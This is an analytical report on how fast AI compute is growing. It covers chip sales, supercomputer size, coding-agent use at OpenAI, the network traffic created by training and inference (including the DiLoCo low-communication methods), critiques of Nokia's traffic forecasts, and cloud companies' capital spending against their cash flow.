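Known construction plans point to slower growth over the next year or so. The record would double about every 11 months if it rose from 1.5 million in November 2026 to the 3.7 million planned for Meta Hyperion in January 2028. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so most sites that could exceed Hyperion by that date are probably already under construction, though Epoch AI may not have found all of them.

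The two rates give very different forecasts for 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates to a leading system in June 2030 that would be 100 times as powerful as Colossus was, equivalent to 20 million H100s. If the record instead doubled every seven months from 1.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2026, it would pass 100 million by June 2030.

### Chip sales and the surge of 2023

Sales of AI chips are a better measure of the whole industry because no single project can affect them much. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of 3.3× growth a year since 2022 seems inconsistent with its October estimate of about 6× in 2023 and 2.5× a year since 2024.

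Both estimates describe the same quantity, quarterly sales, but Epoch AI fitted one line to the whole period in January and gave separate rates for 2023 and later years in October. The sales table published with the January fit already contained both rates. These growth factors come from adding up its estimates for each quarter:

| Period | Sold in first quarter (H100-equivalents) | Sold in last quarter | Growth factor per year |
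|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 91,000 | 534,000 | 5.9× |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 925,000 | 3,890,000 | 2.6× |
| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 71,000 | 3,890,000 | 3.4× |

Chip sales had been growing at about the lower October rate for two years, so that rate doesn't mean they suddenly slowed in 2026. The January line averaged this growth with the surge. Its confidence interval, 2.7× to 4.1×, excludes 2.5× because it assumes a constant rate.

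The way the data were collected makes a small difference too. The January table covers Nvidia and Google from 2022 but Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, so part of the jump at the start of 2024 is artificial. Leaving those three companies out lowers growth from mid-2022 to late 2025 only from 3.4× to 3.2× a year. The missing data don't affect the fit since 2024. Epoch AI also thought the effect on the growth rate was probably minimal, because the three companies made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. But its own table implies that they accounted for about a quarter of the computing power sold then, with Amazon supplying more than half of their share.

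Epoch AI connects the 2023 surge with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's new H100 chip. Nvidia's sales, measured in computing power, rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. Over the next year they rose 5.8-fold, because Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful. An H100 counts as about three A100s, the chip it replaced. By the end of 2023 Nvidia had nearly stopped selling A100s, so it could not repeat the gain from switching chips until it had a new generation to sell.

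That came with the Blackwell generation, whose main chips each count as about 2.5 H100s. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the computing power Nvidia sold rose 2.9-fold. The number of chips fell by 3% because Nvidia sold far fewer H20s, a weak chip designed for China. Excluding H20s, it sold 28% more chips. Either way, most of the growth came from the switch to Blackwell. By the end of 2025, a single Blackwell chip, the B300, accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

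Because so much of the growth comes from new chip generations, a few slow quarters are weak evidence about the trend. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may just reflect the gap before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has started to ship Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. It will probably take several quarters of Rubin sales to find out whether the slowdown is real.

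Google's chips show even more clearly that growth over short periods can mislead. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of TPU chips shipped through Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Doubling every quarter would mean growing 16× a year. But Epoch AI's January table put Google's sales in the third quarter of 2025 at about 0.8 million H100-equivalents, so growth over the year was about 2.5×, the same as for the industry.

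### The choice of unit

AI compute grew 2.6× in a year when measured in H100-equivalents, which count only 8-bit operations. That understates growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which was 4.6× by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the index also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Those features matter because, each time a language model produces a word or piece of a word, the chips have to read the model's parameters and stored information about the preceding text from memory. An agent working on a long task builds up a lot of this stored information. The chips can then spend much of their time waiting for data, so faster memory and better links between chips help more than extra arithmetic capacity.

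If both rates continued for four years, agent capacity would grow about 450-fold and 8-bit capacity about 46-fold. Forecasters shouldn't rely on these projections, because the comparison covers only one year and a large part of the difference may come from a single generation of chips. Still, a company estimating how many agents it can run in 2027 should look at the growth rate for agent capacity, and one planning large training runs should look mainly at the rate for 8-bit capacity.

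The measured growth rate also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* quotes improvements in AI chips of 1.28× a year for 32-bit operations and 1.38× for 16-bit operations, which compound over ten years to about 12-fold and 25-fold. Between 2019 and 2025, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and then partly to 8-bit ones, so a series with a fixed precision misses some of the gain in useful computing power. Switching precision within the series captures that gain but adds jumps that developers cannot keep repeating, because there are only so many bits to remove.

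### Coding agents at OpenAI

The fastest growth rate that anyone has recently fitted is for the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers. Epoch AI fitted trends with breakpoints to data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and found that this use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, has been doubling roughly every month. The median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median was more than $600 a day and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000 a day.

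Usage rose unevenly. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, hardly any change into July, and then a steep climb to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that usage climbed because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the monthly doubling was largely due to one new product, and there is little reason to expect the same rate after everyone has adopted it.

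The rate could not last long in any case. Doubling every month is growth of about 4,100× a year, so the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million a day by August 2027. OpenAI would run out of compute well before then. If it had 2,000 researchers who used an average of $2,000 a day (both numbers are invented), they would use $4 million a day, or about 3% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. After five more doublings, they would use almost the entire budget.

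The dollar figures have other weaknesses as a measure of demand. OpenAI's researchers don't pay the prices used to value their usage, and people generally use more of something that is free to them. If researchers switch to a more expensive model, the dollar value rises even if the amount of text or computing stays the same. OpenAI also says that its figures cover most but not all usage, and that "researcher" includes managers and people who build infrastructure.

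The agents' total running time, a measure that doesn't depend on prices, also rose quickly. It was less than the researchers' total working time before June 2026 and 3.1 times as much by mid-August. This is good evidence that demand can grow very fast without more users, because one person can run many agents at once. Household internet use had no real equivalent, since people can watch only so much video.

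More use of agents doesn't necessarily mean more compute, however. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and over the following week the compute assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so the total hardly changed. Similarly, when researchers start to use more agents, OpenAI can take the chips from other work, in which case the burst doesn't change how many chips the world needs that month.

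Revenue is better evidence of demand, because customers have to pay. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). It grew 3.1× in the first year, 4.7× in the second, and at an annualized rate of 7.5× in the months to August. Growth appears to be accelerating, but there are only three growth rates to compare, and the last is annualized from less than eight months of data.

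New compute grew only about 2.5× a year over the same period. Revenue can outpace it for a while if companies raise prices, serve their models more efficiently or move chips from experiments to paying customers, though eventually there are no more experimental chips to move. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argued that, if current trends continued, a shortage was probably near, especially for the long tasks that agents perform. Customers who needed the best models would then pay more, and everyone else would switch to smaller ones. Demand would still be growing faster than 2.5× a year, but it would raise prices before it increased the number of chips.

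## How much network traffic AI compute creates

AI compute can grow 2.5× a year without network traffic growing nearly as fast. Chips that answer questions in text send very little data per calculation, and a developer that trains a model at two sites can cut the traffic between them 500-fold by having the sites exchange results less often. TeleGeography and the equipment maker Nokia forecast that traffic will grow roughly 13–24% a year over the next decade, close to its recent rate.

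### What training moves between sites

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting text. To put many chips to work on one model, a developer runs several copies of it and repeats the same step many times:

1. Each copy processes different text and works out how every parameter should change.
2. The copies exchange these changes and average them.
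3. Every copy applies the average, which makes them all identical again.

Copies of the model can exchange changes without using a wide-area network if they are all in one building. If half are in Ohio and half in Virginia, a full set of changes has to travel in each direction between the two states at every training step.

The simplest case is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word). Let *N* be the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, and *B* the batch size, the number of tokens all copies of the model together process in one step. Let *k* be the number of bytes per parameter that cross between the two sites in each step, counting both directions.

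Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the changes takes about four more, so the training compute is

C = 6ND

Training takes D/B steps, and each step moves kN bytes. The total traffic between the sites is therefore

kN × D/B = kC/(6B)

For a given amount of compute, the size of the model doesn't affect total traffic. A model twice as large trains on half as many tokens, so there are half as many exchanges, each twice as big.

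Traffic grows as fast as compute only if the batch size stays the same. Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year and developers double the batch size each year, partly to keep more chips busy at once. Traffic then grows 2.5× a year. (The doubling is an invented rate, and it could not continue indefinitely, because beyond some size a larger batch teaches the model little more per step.)

Two design choices increase traffic. The first, common in large models, is to use only some of the parameters on each token. This saves compute, but the sites still have to exchange changes to all the parameters. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters on each token creates ten times as much traffic per unit of compute as a dense model, which uses all of them. The second is to train across more sites. With an efficient method of averaging, two sites send two sets of changes per step in total, while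 four sites send six.

### A worked example

This example uses invented inputs. A model has 10¹² parameters, and each site sends 2 bytes per parameter, or 2 TB per exchange. If the sites exchange updates after every 10-second step, the link between them must carry about 1.6 Tb/s each way. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, the average falls to about 3.2 Gb/s.

Suppose the developer trains on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 40 million. That takes 500,000 steps, or 58 days, and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. With an exchange at every step, the run moves 2 exabytes in total, or about 1 exabyte a month. ITU estimates that the world's fixed lines carried about 600 exabytes a month in 2025, so the run's traffic would equal less than 0.2% of that. With an exchange every 500 steps, the whole run moves 4 petabytes, about 3%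 of what Fermilab alone sent over ESnet in 2024.

The averages don't show how uneven the traffic is. A 3.2 Gb/s link would need the full 5,000 seconds to deliver one set of changes, so the chips would have to keep training during the transfer. If they waited instead, a 100 Gb/s link would deliver the changes in 160 seconds, and the developer would lose about 3% of its chip time.

### Training with fewer exchanges

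Simply skipping exchanges would let the copies drift apart. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication training"), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues first described in 2023, limits this drift. Each site trains its own copy for a few hundred steps, then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones to get its change. The sites average their changes and apply the result with momentum, so part of the previous rounds' changes carries over. Every site then starts again from the same parameters. If *H* is the number of steps between exchanges, the total traffic becomes kC/(6BH).

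*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares DiLoCo with ordinary training and with a variant the paper proposes. The table gives the results for a language model. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Perplexity, 2 nodes | Data exchanged, 2 nodes (GB) | Perplexity, 4 nodes | Data exchanged, 4 nodes (GB) |
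|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 34.13 | 200,000 | 34.12 | 300,000 |
| DiLoCo | 128 | 35.35 | 94.0 | 33.33 | 141.0 |
| DiLoCo | 512 | 36.37 | 23.6 | 35.99 | 35.5 |
| Decoupled momentum | 128 | 35.48 | 6.7 | 35.48 | 16.8 |

At 512 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo's perplexity was 5–7% worse than with ordinary training. At 128 steps, it was 4% worse with two nodes and 2% better with four. These differences are probably partly noise. On an image model in the same paper, DiLoCo with two nodes at 512 steps was 17% worse than ordinary training, but with four nodes it was 9% better.

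The savings in data are harder to interpret. Exchanging data every 512 steps instead of every 128 cuts the data by a factor of four, as expected. Exchanging every 128 steps instead of every step should cut it 128-fold, but the table implies a cut of more than 2,000-fold, so the baseline probably sent data more than once per step or differed in some other way.

Perplexities in the thirties also suggest a small model or a short training run, while frontier developers care about very large models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on what these methods mean for AI governance, cites more encouraging work by Zachary Charles and colleagues. They found that DiLoCo works better as models grow and that it beats ordinary training in some settings. The method also still works when sites miss an exchange or train on different kinds of data.

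Later versions try to make the method practical at scale. Streaming DiLoCo sends the parameters in pieces while the chips keep working, which smooths out bursts of traffic. *DiLoCoX* (2025) adapts the method to models of more than 100 billion parameters on slow links, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) continues this work.

A change in *H* shifts the level of traffic once. A developer that moves from exchanging every step to exchanging every 500 steps cuts its traffic 500-fold, and afterward traffic grows with compute and batch size as before. Moving from one site to two raises traffic between sites from zero, so a growth rate measured while developers are making that move would be useless as a baseline.

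### Multi-site training in practice

Companies have built links for training across sites, but their published figures measure capacity and purchases, not traffic. According to om.co's *Say Hello to the Internet of AI*, Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year for a network that joins its Fairwater AI campuses into a single system. The total capacity of the wide-area links in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, reached 18,000 Tbps by late 2025, triple its level at the end of the company's 2024 fiscal year. That capacity grew about 2.2× a year, far faster than international internet bandwidth, which grew 23% a year, and not much slower than AI chip sales.

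The link in the worked example would use about 0.01% of Azure's capacity, even with an exchange at every step. A company with this much fiber may not need DiLoCo, because idle chips cost it more than busy links do.

Purchases of bandwidth to connect data centers have also grown quickly, rising 330% at the US network company Zayo between 2020 and 2024, or about 44% a year. In Memphis, where xAI built Colossus, long-haul and metro connections grew from 0.3 Tbps in 2023 to 13.2 Tbps in 2024. A single project can cause a jump like that in one city, so it is a poor guide to next year's growth there or elsewhere. Zayo expects AI-related demand for bandwidth to grow two- to sixfold by 2030. The low end of that range is no faster than the growth of ordinary traffic.

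Most traffic between chips still stays inside the building. Om.co puts the capacity of Jupiter, the network inside Google's data centers, at 13,000 Tbps in late 2024. That is twice the international bandwidth the whole world used that year.

Training is only one reason to connect data centers. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) reports that Google moves computing jobs between data centers to find available power and chips, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks. Copying a finished model adds little traffic. Sending a 2 TB model to 100 sites every day would create 6 petabytes a month.

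### Text, video and agents

Inference, which means running a finished model, moves very little data if the model reads and writes text. To process one token, a dense model performs about two operations per parameter. A token of English text is about 4 bytes. For a model with 10¹² parameters and the batch size in the worked example, the amounts of data are:

| Work | Data moved per 10¹⁸ operations |
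|---|---|
| Training at two sites, exchange every step | 17 GB |
| Training at two sites, exchange every 500 steps | 33 MB |
| Text inference | 2 MB |

The amount of traffic AI chips create depends far more on how developers use them than on how many they have. Suppose that 15 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number running at the end of 2025, only processed text with this model, at a fifth of their peak 16-bit speed. They would process about 130 trillion tokens a day, creating about 0.016 exabytes of traffic a month. With a model 100 times smaller, they would create 1.6 exabytes a month, still only a few thousandths of the world's traffic. If a quarter of the chips instead trained models at pairs of sites, they would create 32 exabytes a month if the sites exchanged data at every training step, but less than 0.1 exabytes if they did so every 500 steps.

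The estimate for text is close to a published number. In March 2026 Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, said that AI systems process 100 trillion tokens a day, according to RCR Wireless' *AI workloads require a total structural reset in networks, says Nokia* (2026). At 4 bytes each, those tokens come to 0.012 exabytes a month.

Video creates far more traffic than text. One minute at 5 Mbps takes 37.5 MB, as much as 9 million tokens of text. Someone whose smart glasses streamed video to an AI model for two hours a day would upload 135 GB a month, and 100 million such people would upload 13.5 exabytes a month. Whether that happens depends on how many people want the glasses and how much processing the glasses can do themselves, neither of which a forecast of chip sales includes.

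Agents create traffic where users would not notice it. Suppose a user asks for a travel plan and the agent calls a model 200 times, sending 50,000 tokens of accumulated text each time. The calls move 40 MB, about as much as a minute of video, but the request and the finished plan use only a few kilobytes on the user's own connection. If the agent and the model are in the same building, the 40 MB never reach a wide-area network. If the provider stores the accumulated text between calls, most of it doesn't need to be sent again. Loading 100 web pages of 2 MB each would move another 200 MB.

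### Forecasts of AI traffic

TeleGeography forecasts how much international bandwidth will be used, including on private networks but not on domestic links. Mauldin puts expected growth at 24% a year from 2025 to 2035, or about 8.6-fold over the decade, down from 29% in 2024. If new compute kept growing 2.5× a year, international bandwidth per unit of new compute would halve every year.

TeleGeography cannot separate AI from other uses of these links. Its closest category is content providers, which includes the big cloud companies and AI developers. Content providers used 75% of international bandwidth in 2025, and TeleGeography expects their use to grow 9-fold by 2035. This implies that everyone else's use will grow about 7-fold (between 6-fold and 9-fold, given rounding). So TeleGeography does not expect AI to make bandwidth use grow much faster among the companies that use AI most than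 among the rest.

The late-2025 edition of Nokia's *Global network traffic report* covers much more of the network. It forecasts wide-area traffic for consumers and businesses, including companies' private networks but excluding traffic that stays on one campus. In its three scenarios, traffic grows 13%, 16% or 22% a year from 2024, reaching 2,277, 3,096 or 4,878 exabytes a month in 2034. In the middle scenario, AI traffic grows 23% a year to 921 exabytes a month, 30% of the total. All other traffic grows 15% a year, so AI raises the overall growth rate by only about one percentage point.

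Those 921 exabytes do not include an estimate of training traffic. Nokia also estimates that links between data centers will carry 3,260 exabytes a month in 2034, but that figure covers only inference and counts the same data again on each link, so an answer that crosses four links on its way to the user counts four times. Only 7% of the 3,260 exabytes is on links between different cloud companies.

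### How Nokia's forecasts have changed

Nokia has published four editions of this forecast, each with a different end year. Converge Digest's *Nokia* (2023) reported the first. The 2024 edition of Nokia's *Global network traffic report* extended the forecast to 2033, and Nokia (2026) announced the newest, which runs to 2035, on 4 November. The table's last column converts the forecasts to a common year by assuming constant growth within each scenario.

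| Edition | Forecast (exabytes a month) | Growth per year | Implied traffic in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,443–3,109 in 2030 | 22–25% | 2,443–3,109 |
| 2024 | 3,280–6,641 in 2033 | 18–27% | 2,000–3,200 |
| 2025 | 2,277–4,878 in 2034 | 13–22% | 1,400–2,200 |
| 2026 | 3,789 in 2035 | About 17% | About 1,700 |

The top of the 2025 range is below the bottom of the 2023 range. If the newest edition is right, a network operator that planned for 2030 using the lowest figure in the first edition would have about 40% more capacity than it needs.

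The ranges exaggerate the change between 2024 and 2025 because Nokia changed its scenarios. In 2025 it dropped the highest scenario, "disruptive", and added a "conservative" one below "moderate", which had been the lowest and became the middle one. For scenarios with the same name, the 2030 forecasts fell by 12–14%. Much of that drop came from mobile traffic, where Nokia's moderate forecast for 2033 fell from 706 exabytes a month to about 430.

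The first three editions seem to cover roughly the same traffic. The growth rates in the 2024 edition imply about 620 exabytes a month in 2023, and those in the 2025 edition imply about 690 in 2024. If the 2023 edition started from 2022, it implies about 500 for that year, which is consistent with the other two figures.

Nokia's newest edition probably counts more traffic as AI. It forecasts that AI will account for 44% of traffic in 2035, compared with 30% in 2034 in the previous edition. *Nokia Forecasts Global Network Traffic to Reach 3,789 EB per Month* (Baburajan K, 2026) breaks the 44% down into 694 exabytes a month of ordinary traffic that AI has increased, 439 on consumer and business access lines, and 548 of "cloud AI workflows", mostly agents exchanging data with models, databases and other software. The 2025 edition forecast 537 exabytes a month of similar machine-to-machine traffic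 for 2034, but Nokia cannot have counted this in its AI total, because that total included only 269 exabytes of direct AI use.

Without the cloud workflows, Nokia's new forecast for AI traffic is 1,133 exabytes a month in 2035. Its old forecast of 921 exabytes a month for 2034, extended by a year at 23% growth, gives the same figure. So on the older definition, the AI forecast has not changed, and the forecast for total traffic has fallen by about 10%.

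Nokia has revised its estimate of current traffic much more than its long-term forecast. In the 2025 edition, agents already created 66 exabytes a month of machine-to-machine traffic, and growth of 26% a year would have made that 83 exabytes in 2026. In the new edition, agents' traffic grows 160-fold to 585 exabytes a month in 2035, which implies less than 4 exabytes a month in 2026. The two editions may define agents differently. But because the starting point fell by a factor of about 20 while the end point hardly moved, the forecast must depend on Nokia's assumptions about how people and companies will use agents, rather than on extrapolation from measured growth.

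In slides about the 2024 forecast, Nokia (2024) estimated how much each assumption could change the result. Adoption of cloud-based virtual and augmented reality was a larger source of uncertainty than AI. Faster or slower adoption changed the growth rate of fixed traffic by 6 percentage points either way. Devices that use AI to sharpen low-resolution video could lower growth by 1.7 points and leave traffic 16% lower by 2033.

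### Bubley's objections

In *Nokia Global Network Traffic Report*, a review of Nokia's 2025 report, the telecoms analyst Dean Bubley considers the study pretty good overall but says it makes assertions where it needs evidence. His most damaging objection concerns "indirect" AI traffic, the extra video and social media that people consume because AI recommended it.

Indirect traffic makes up 652 of the 921 exabytes a month that Nokia forecasts for AI in 2034. Without it, AI's share of total traffic that year falls from 30% to 11%. To estimate indirect traffic, Nokia has to compare actual traffic with what traffic would have been without AI recommendations, which nobody can observe. Bubley points out that YouTube, TikTok and Facebook have recommended content for years, and he thinks automatic playback raised traffic more than recommendations did. People's limited time also restricts how much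 traffic better recommendations can add.

Bubley also objects that none of Nokia's scenarios has traffic falling, and even the conservative one has it growing 13% a year. He suggests traffic could fall if people spend time on text chatbots that they used to spend on video, or if AI runs on their own devices. An agent in a data center could also watch five videos for a user and send back only the highlights, which would reduce traffic on the access line. These effects are plausible, but Bubley does not estimate their size, and ITU's totals have so far kept growing 16–18% a year. They support adding a scenario below 13% much more than they support planning on a decline.

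Bubley's third objection is that Nokia's figures may leave out the data on cloud companies' private fiber, which would make them too low. People in the industry tell him that this traffic can be many times the traffic on access lines. If Bubley is right, Nokia overstates AI's effect on home and mobile connections and understates it on the links between data centers. A company that sells home broadband should then lower Nokia's forecast, and one that lays long-distance fiber should raise it.

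Some evidence supports Nokia. Its middle scenario has total traffic growing 16% a year, which matches ITU's recent figures for fixed lines, so the total does not depend on an AI boom. Nokia has also lowered its forecasts when growth fell short, and the 2025 edition allows for better video compression and weak demand for virtual reality headsets. Uploads are growing 21.7% a year, more than twice as fast as downloads, according to data from the broadband analytics firm OpenVault cited by Om.co. Nokia's account of AI would predict this. Bubley doubts that AI will cause a surge in uploads, since people have long sent backups, camera footage and video calls. OpenVault's figure does not show what the extra uploads contain.

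Nokia's sales also point to heavy demand between data centers. Its sales to AI and cloud customers grew 49% in the first quarter of 2026, while its sales to telecom companies fell 2%, according to Fierce Network's *Nokia* (2026). These figures support Bubley's view of where the traffic is at least as well as they support Nokia's. The growing sales to AI and cloud customers also give Nokia a commercial interest in a forecast of rapid growth.

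### Is AI already a fifth of traffic?

On the earnings call for that quarter, in April 2026, Hotard said that AI accounts for about 20% of network traffic, or roughly 80 exabytes a month. Those numbers imply that the world's networks carry about 400 exabytes a month, which is less than ITU's 2025 estimate of about 600 for fixed lines alone. TelecomLead gives Ericsson's figure for mobile networks as 210 in the first quarter of 2026.

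Nokia's newest edition implies a total of about 950 exabytes a month in 2026. Dividing its forecasts for 2035 by the expected growth gives two very different figures for AI's part of that:

| AI traffic in 2026 | Exabytes a month | Share of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications themselves ("AI-native") | About 16 | 2% |
| Hotard's figure | About 80 | 8% |
| AI applications plus ordinary traffic that AI has increased | About 180 | 19% |

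Hotard's percentage is therefore consistent with Nokia's report if AI traffic includes the extra video people watch because of recommendations. His volume is less than half of what that definition implies and five times what AI applications create. He may have used a narrower definition of network traffic, but a forecast should not use his percentage and volume together without such a definition.

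Little of this traffic can be conversation with chatbots, judging by an earlier version of the claim. In March, Hotard put AI at 77 exabytes a month and 1.3 trillion sessions a year, or about 710 MB per session, which is equivalent to 19 minutes of video at 5 Mbps. In the same speech, he mentioned 100 trillion tokens a day, which is about 28,000 tokens per session, or 0.1 MB of text.

He also said that 53.5% of AI traffic runs over mobile networks. That would be 41 exabytes a month, or a fifth of all mobile data by Ericsson's count. Generative AI made up 0.31% of mobile data at the one operator where Ericsson measured it. Nokia studied more than 50 AI applications and concluded that AI traffic is at an early stage in most mobile networks, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Nokia's AI Applications Study*.

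Chatbots and agents generate about 16 exabytes of traffic a month, and Nokia expects that to grow 58% a year. In the first year, that growth would add about 9 exabytes a month, or 1% of all traffic.

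## What could speed up or slow down the growth of AI compute

Training compute probably cannot keep growing 5× a year for much longer. Training runs are approaching the longest duration that makes economic sense, and the largest runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. It is harder to predict how fast the chip supply will grow. The largest cloud companies no longer earn enough cash to cover what they spend on AI infrastructure, but in 2026 they increased that spending faster than before.

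### What makes training compute grow

The compute of a training run is a product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak speed achieved × length of run

The table combines the growth of leading systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* with Epoch AI's estimate for run length. The last column divides the total using logarithms.

| Factor | Growth per year | Part of total growth |
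|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 29% |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 29% |
| Length of run | 1.4× | 21% |
| Remainder | 1.4× | 21% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

Part of the remainder comes from developers getting more out of each chip. Large runs typically achieve about 40% of peak speed, so further improvement could increase compute by a factor of at most about 2.5. The slower-growing government machines in the supercomputer figures probably explain another part.

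Chips should keep improving, though in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 2× a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at 49% a year over nine years. Forecasts spanning several chip generations can reasonably use 49% a year as a baseline, but it is a poor guide to any single year.

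The number of chips depends mostly on money. Without adjusting for inflation, performance per dollar rose 45% a year. New compute grew 2.5× a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.7× a year. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies grew at a similar rate, about 70% a year. If spending stopped growing, new compute would grow only about 1.45× a year.

### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

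A developer that wants to release a model on a certain date can train it for longer only by starting earlier, with older chips and less efficient algorithms. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a logarithmic rate *g*. For a run of *T* years, the result is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

The first factor is the benefit of more training time, and the second is the penalty for starting earlier. Their product is largest when T = 1/g.

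Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3× a year, so developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result. It puts the improvement in chips' performance per dollar at 1.35× a year, a little lower than its newer estimate. These rates give g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening by 1.4× a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

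Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute will fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless developers add chips faster. To stay at 5×, they would have to multiply the number of chips in the largest runs by 2.2 each year instead of 1.6. Epoch AI thinks they might do this by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites, which would also create more traffic between data centers.

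Faster research would shorten the limit, because a developer would lose more by starting early. If algorithms improved 10× a year, the formula would give a best length of only 4.6 months.

### One run's share of the chip supply

If the largest training run grows 5× a year and new compute grows 2.5×, the run's share of new compute doubles every year. "Share" here means the run's compute divided by everything that one year's newly sold chips could compute in a year. Starting from an illustrative 3%, the share would grow like this:

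| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new compute | 3% | 6% | 12% | 24% | 48% | 96% |

It would reach 100% just after year 5, so one of the two trends has to change before then. In general, the time until the share reaches 100% is

years = ln(1 / starting share) / ln(growth factor of the run / growth factor of new compute)

If training compute grows by 4× to 6× a year, which is Epoch AI's interval, the 3% share would reach 100% in four to seven and a half years.

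The true starting share may be lower. Chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, these could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used 0.3% of that. From 0.3%, the share would take more than eight years to reach 100%. But developers may since have done much larger runs without publishing the figures.

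The practical limit is well below 100% because developers also need chips to run experiments and serve customers, and no single company has most of the world's supply. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20%, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half.

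These developers' compute can therefore grow faster than the world total for a few more years. Once their shares stop rising, Epoch AI expects their growth to slow toward that of the whole industry, unless the industry speeds up. To keep compute growing 4× a year at that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Even just doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

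AI compute would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. If spending stayed flat after years in which the amount of compute added grew 2.5× annually, the installed total would still grow about 1.9× in the first year and 1.7× in the second, as long as chips kept improving and owners kept the old ones running.

### Capital spending and cash flow

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

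The five companies spent $230 billion that quarter, more than the $199 billion they took in from operations, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. A year earlier they had a surplus of $61 billion. This is not a strong source, but other sources also suggest that spending overtook operating cash flow, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the change to the second quarter.

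The forecast date was about right, but neither capital spending nor operating cash flow grew as expected. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, capital spending at four large cloud companies rose 108%, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%, according to CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). On the earlier trends, capital spending would have exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, was already negative in the second quarter of 2026. Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026) reported that Meta's turned negative in the third quarter. Of the four companies, only Microsoft still covered its capital spending from operating cash flow.

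A baseline of steady growth has recently been too low for spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports a smaller rise for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 84% over the year, but that is also above the trend. Compute may not have accelerated as much, since FactSet (2026) attributes part of the spending planned for 2026 to higher component prices, especially for memory chips.

A company that spends more than it takes in can use its savings, borrow or issue shares. Anthropic's recent borrowing suggests that lenders are willing to finance a lot of growth. It announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly that much debt behind the plan:

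- Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A special-purpose company buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
- Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment.

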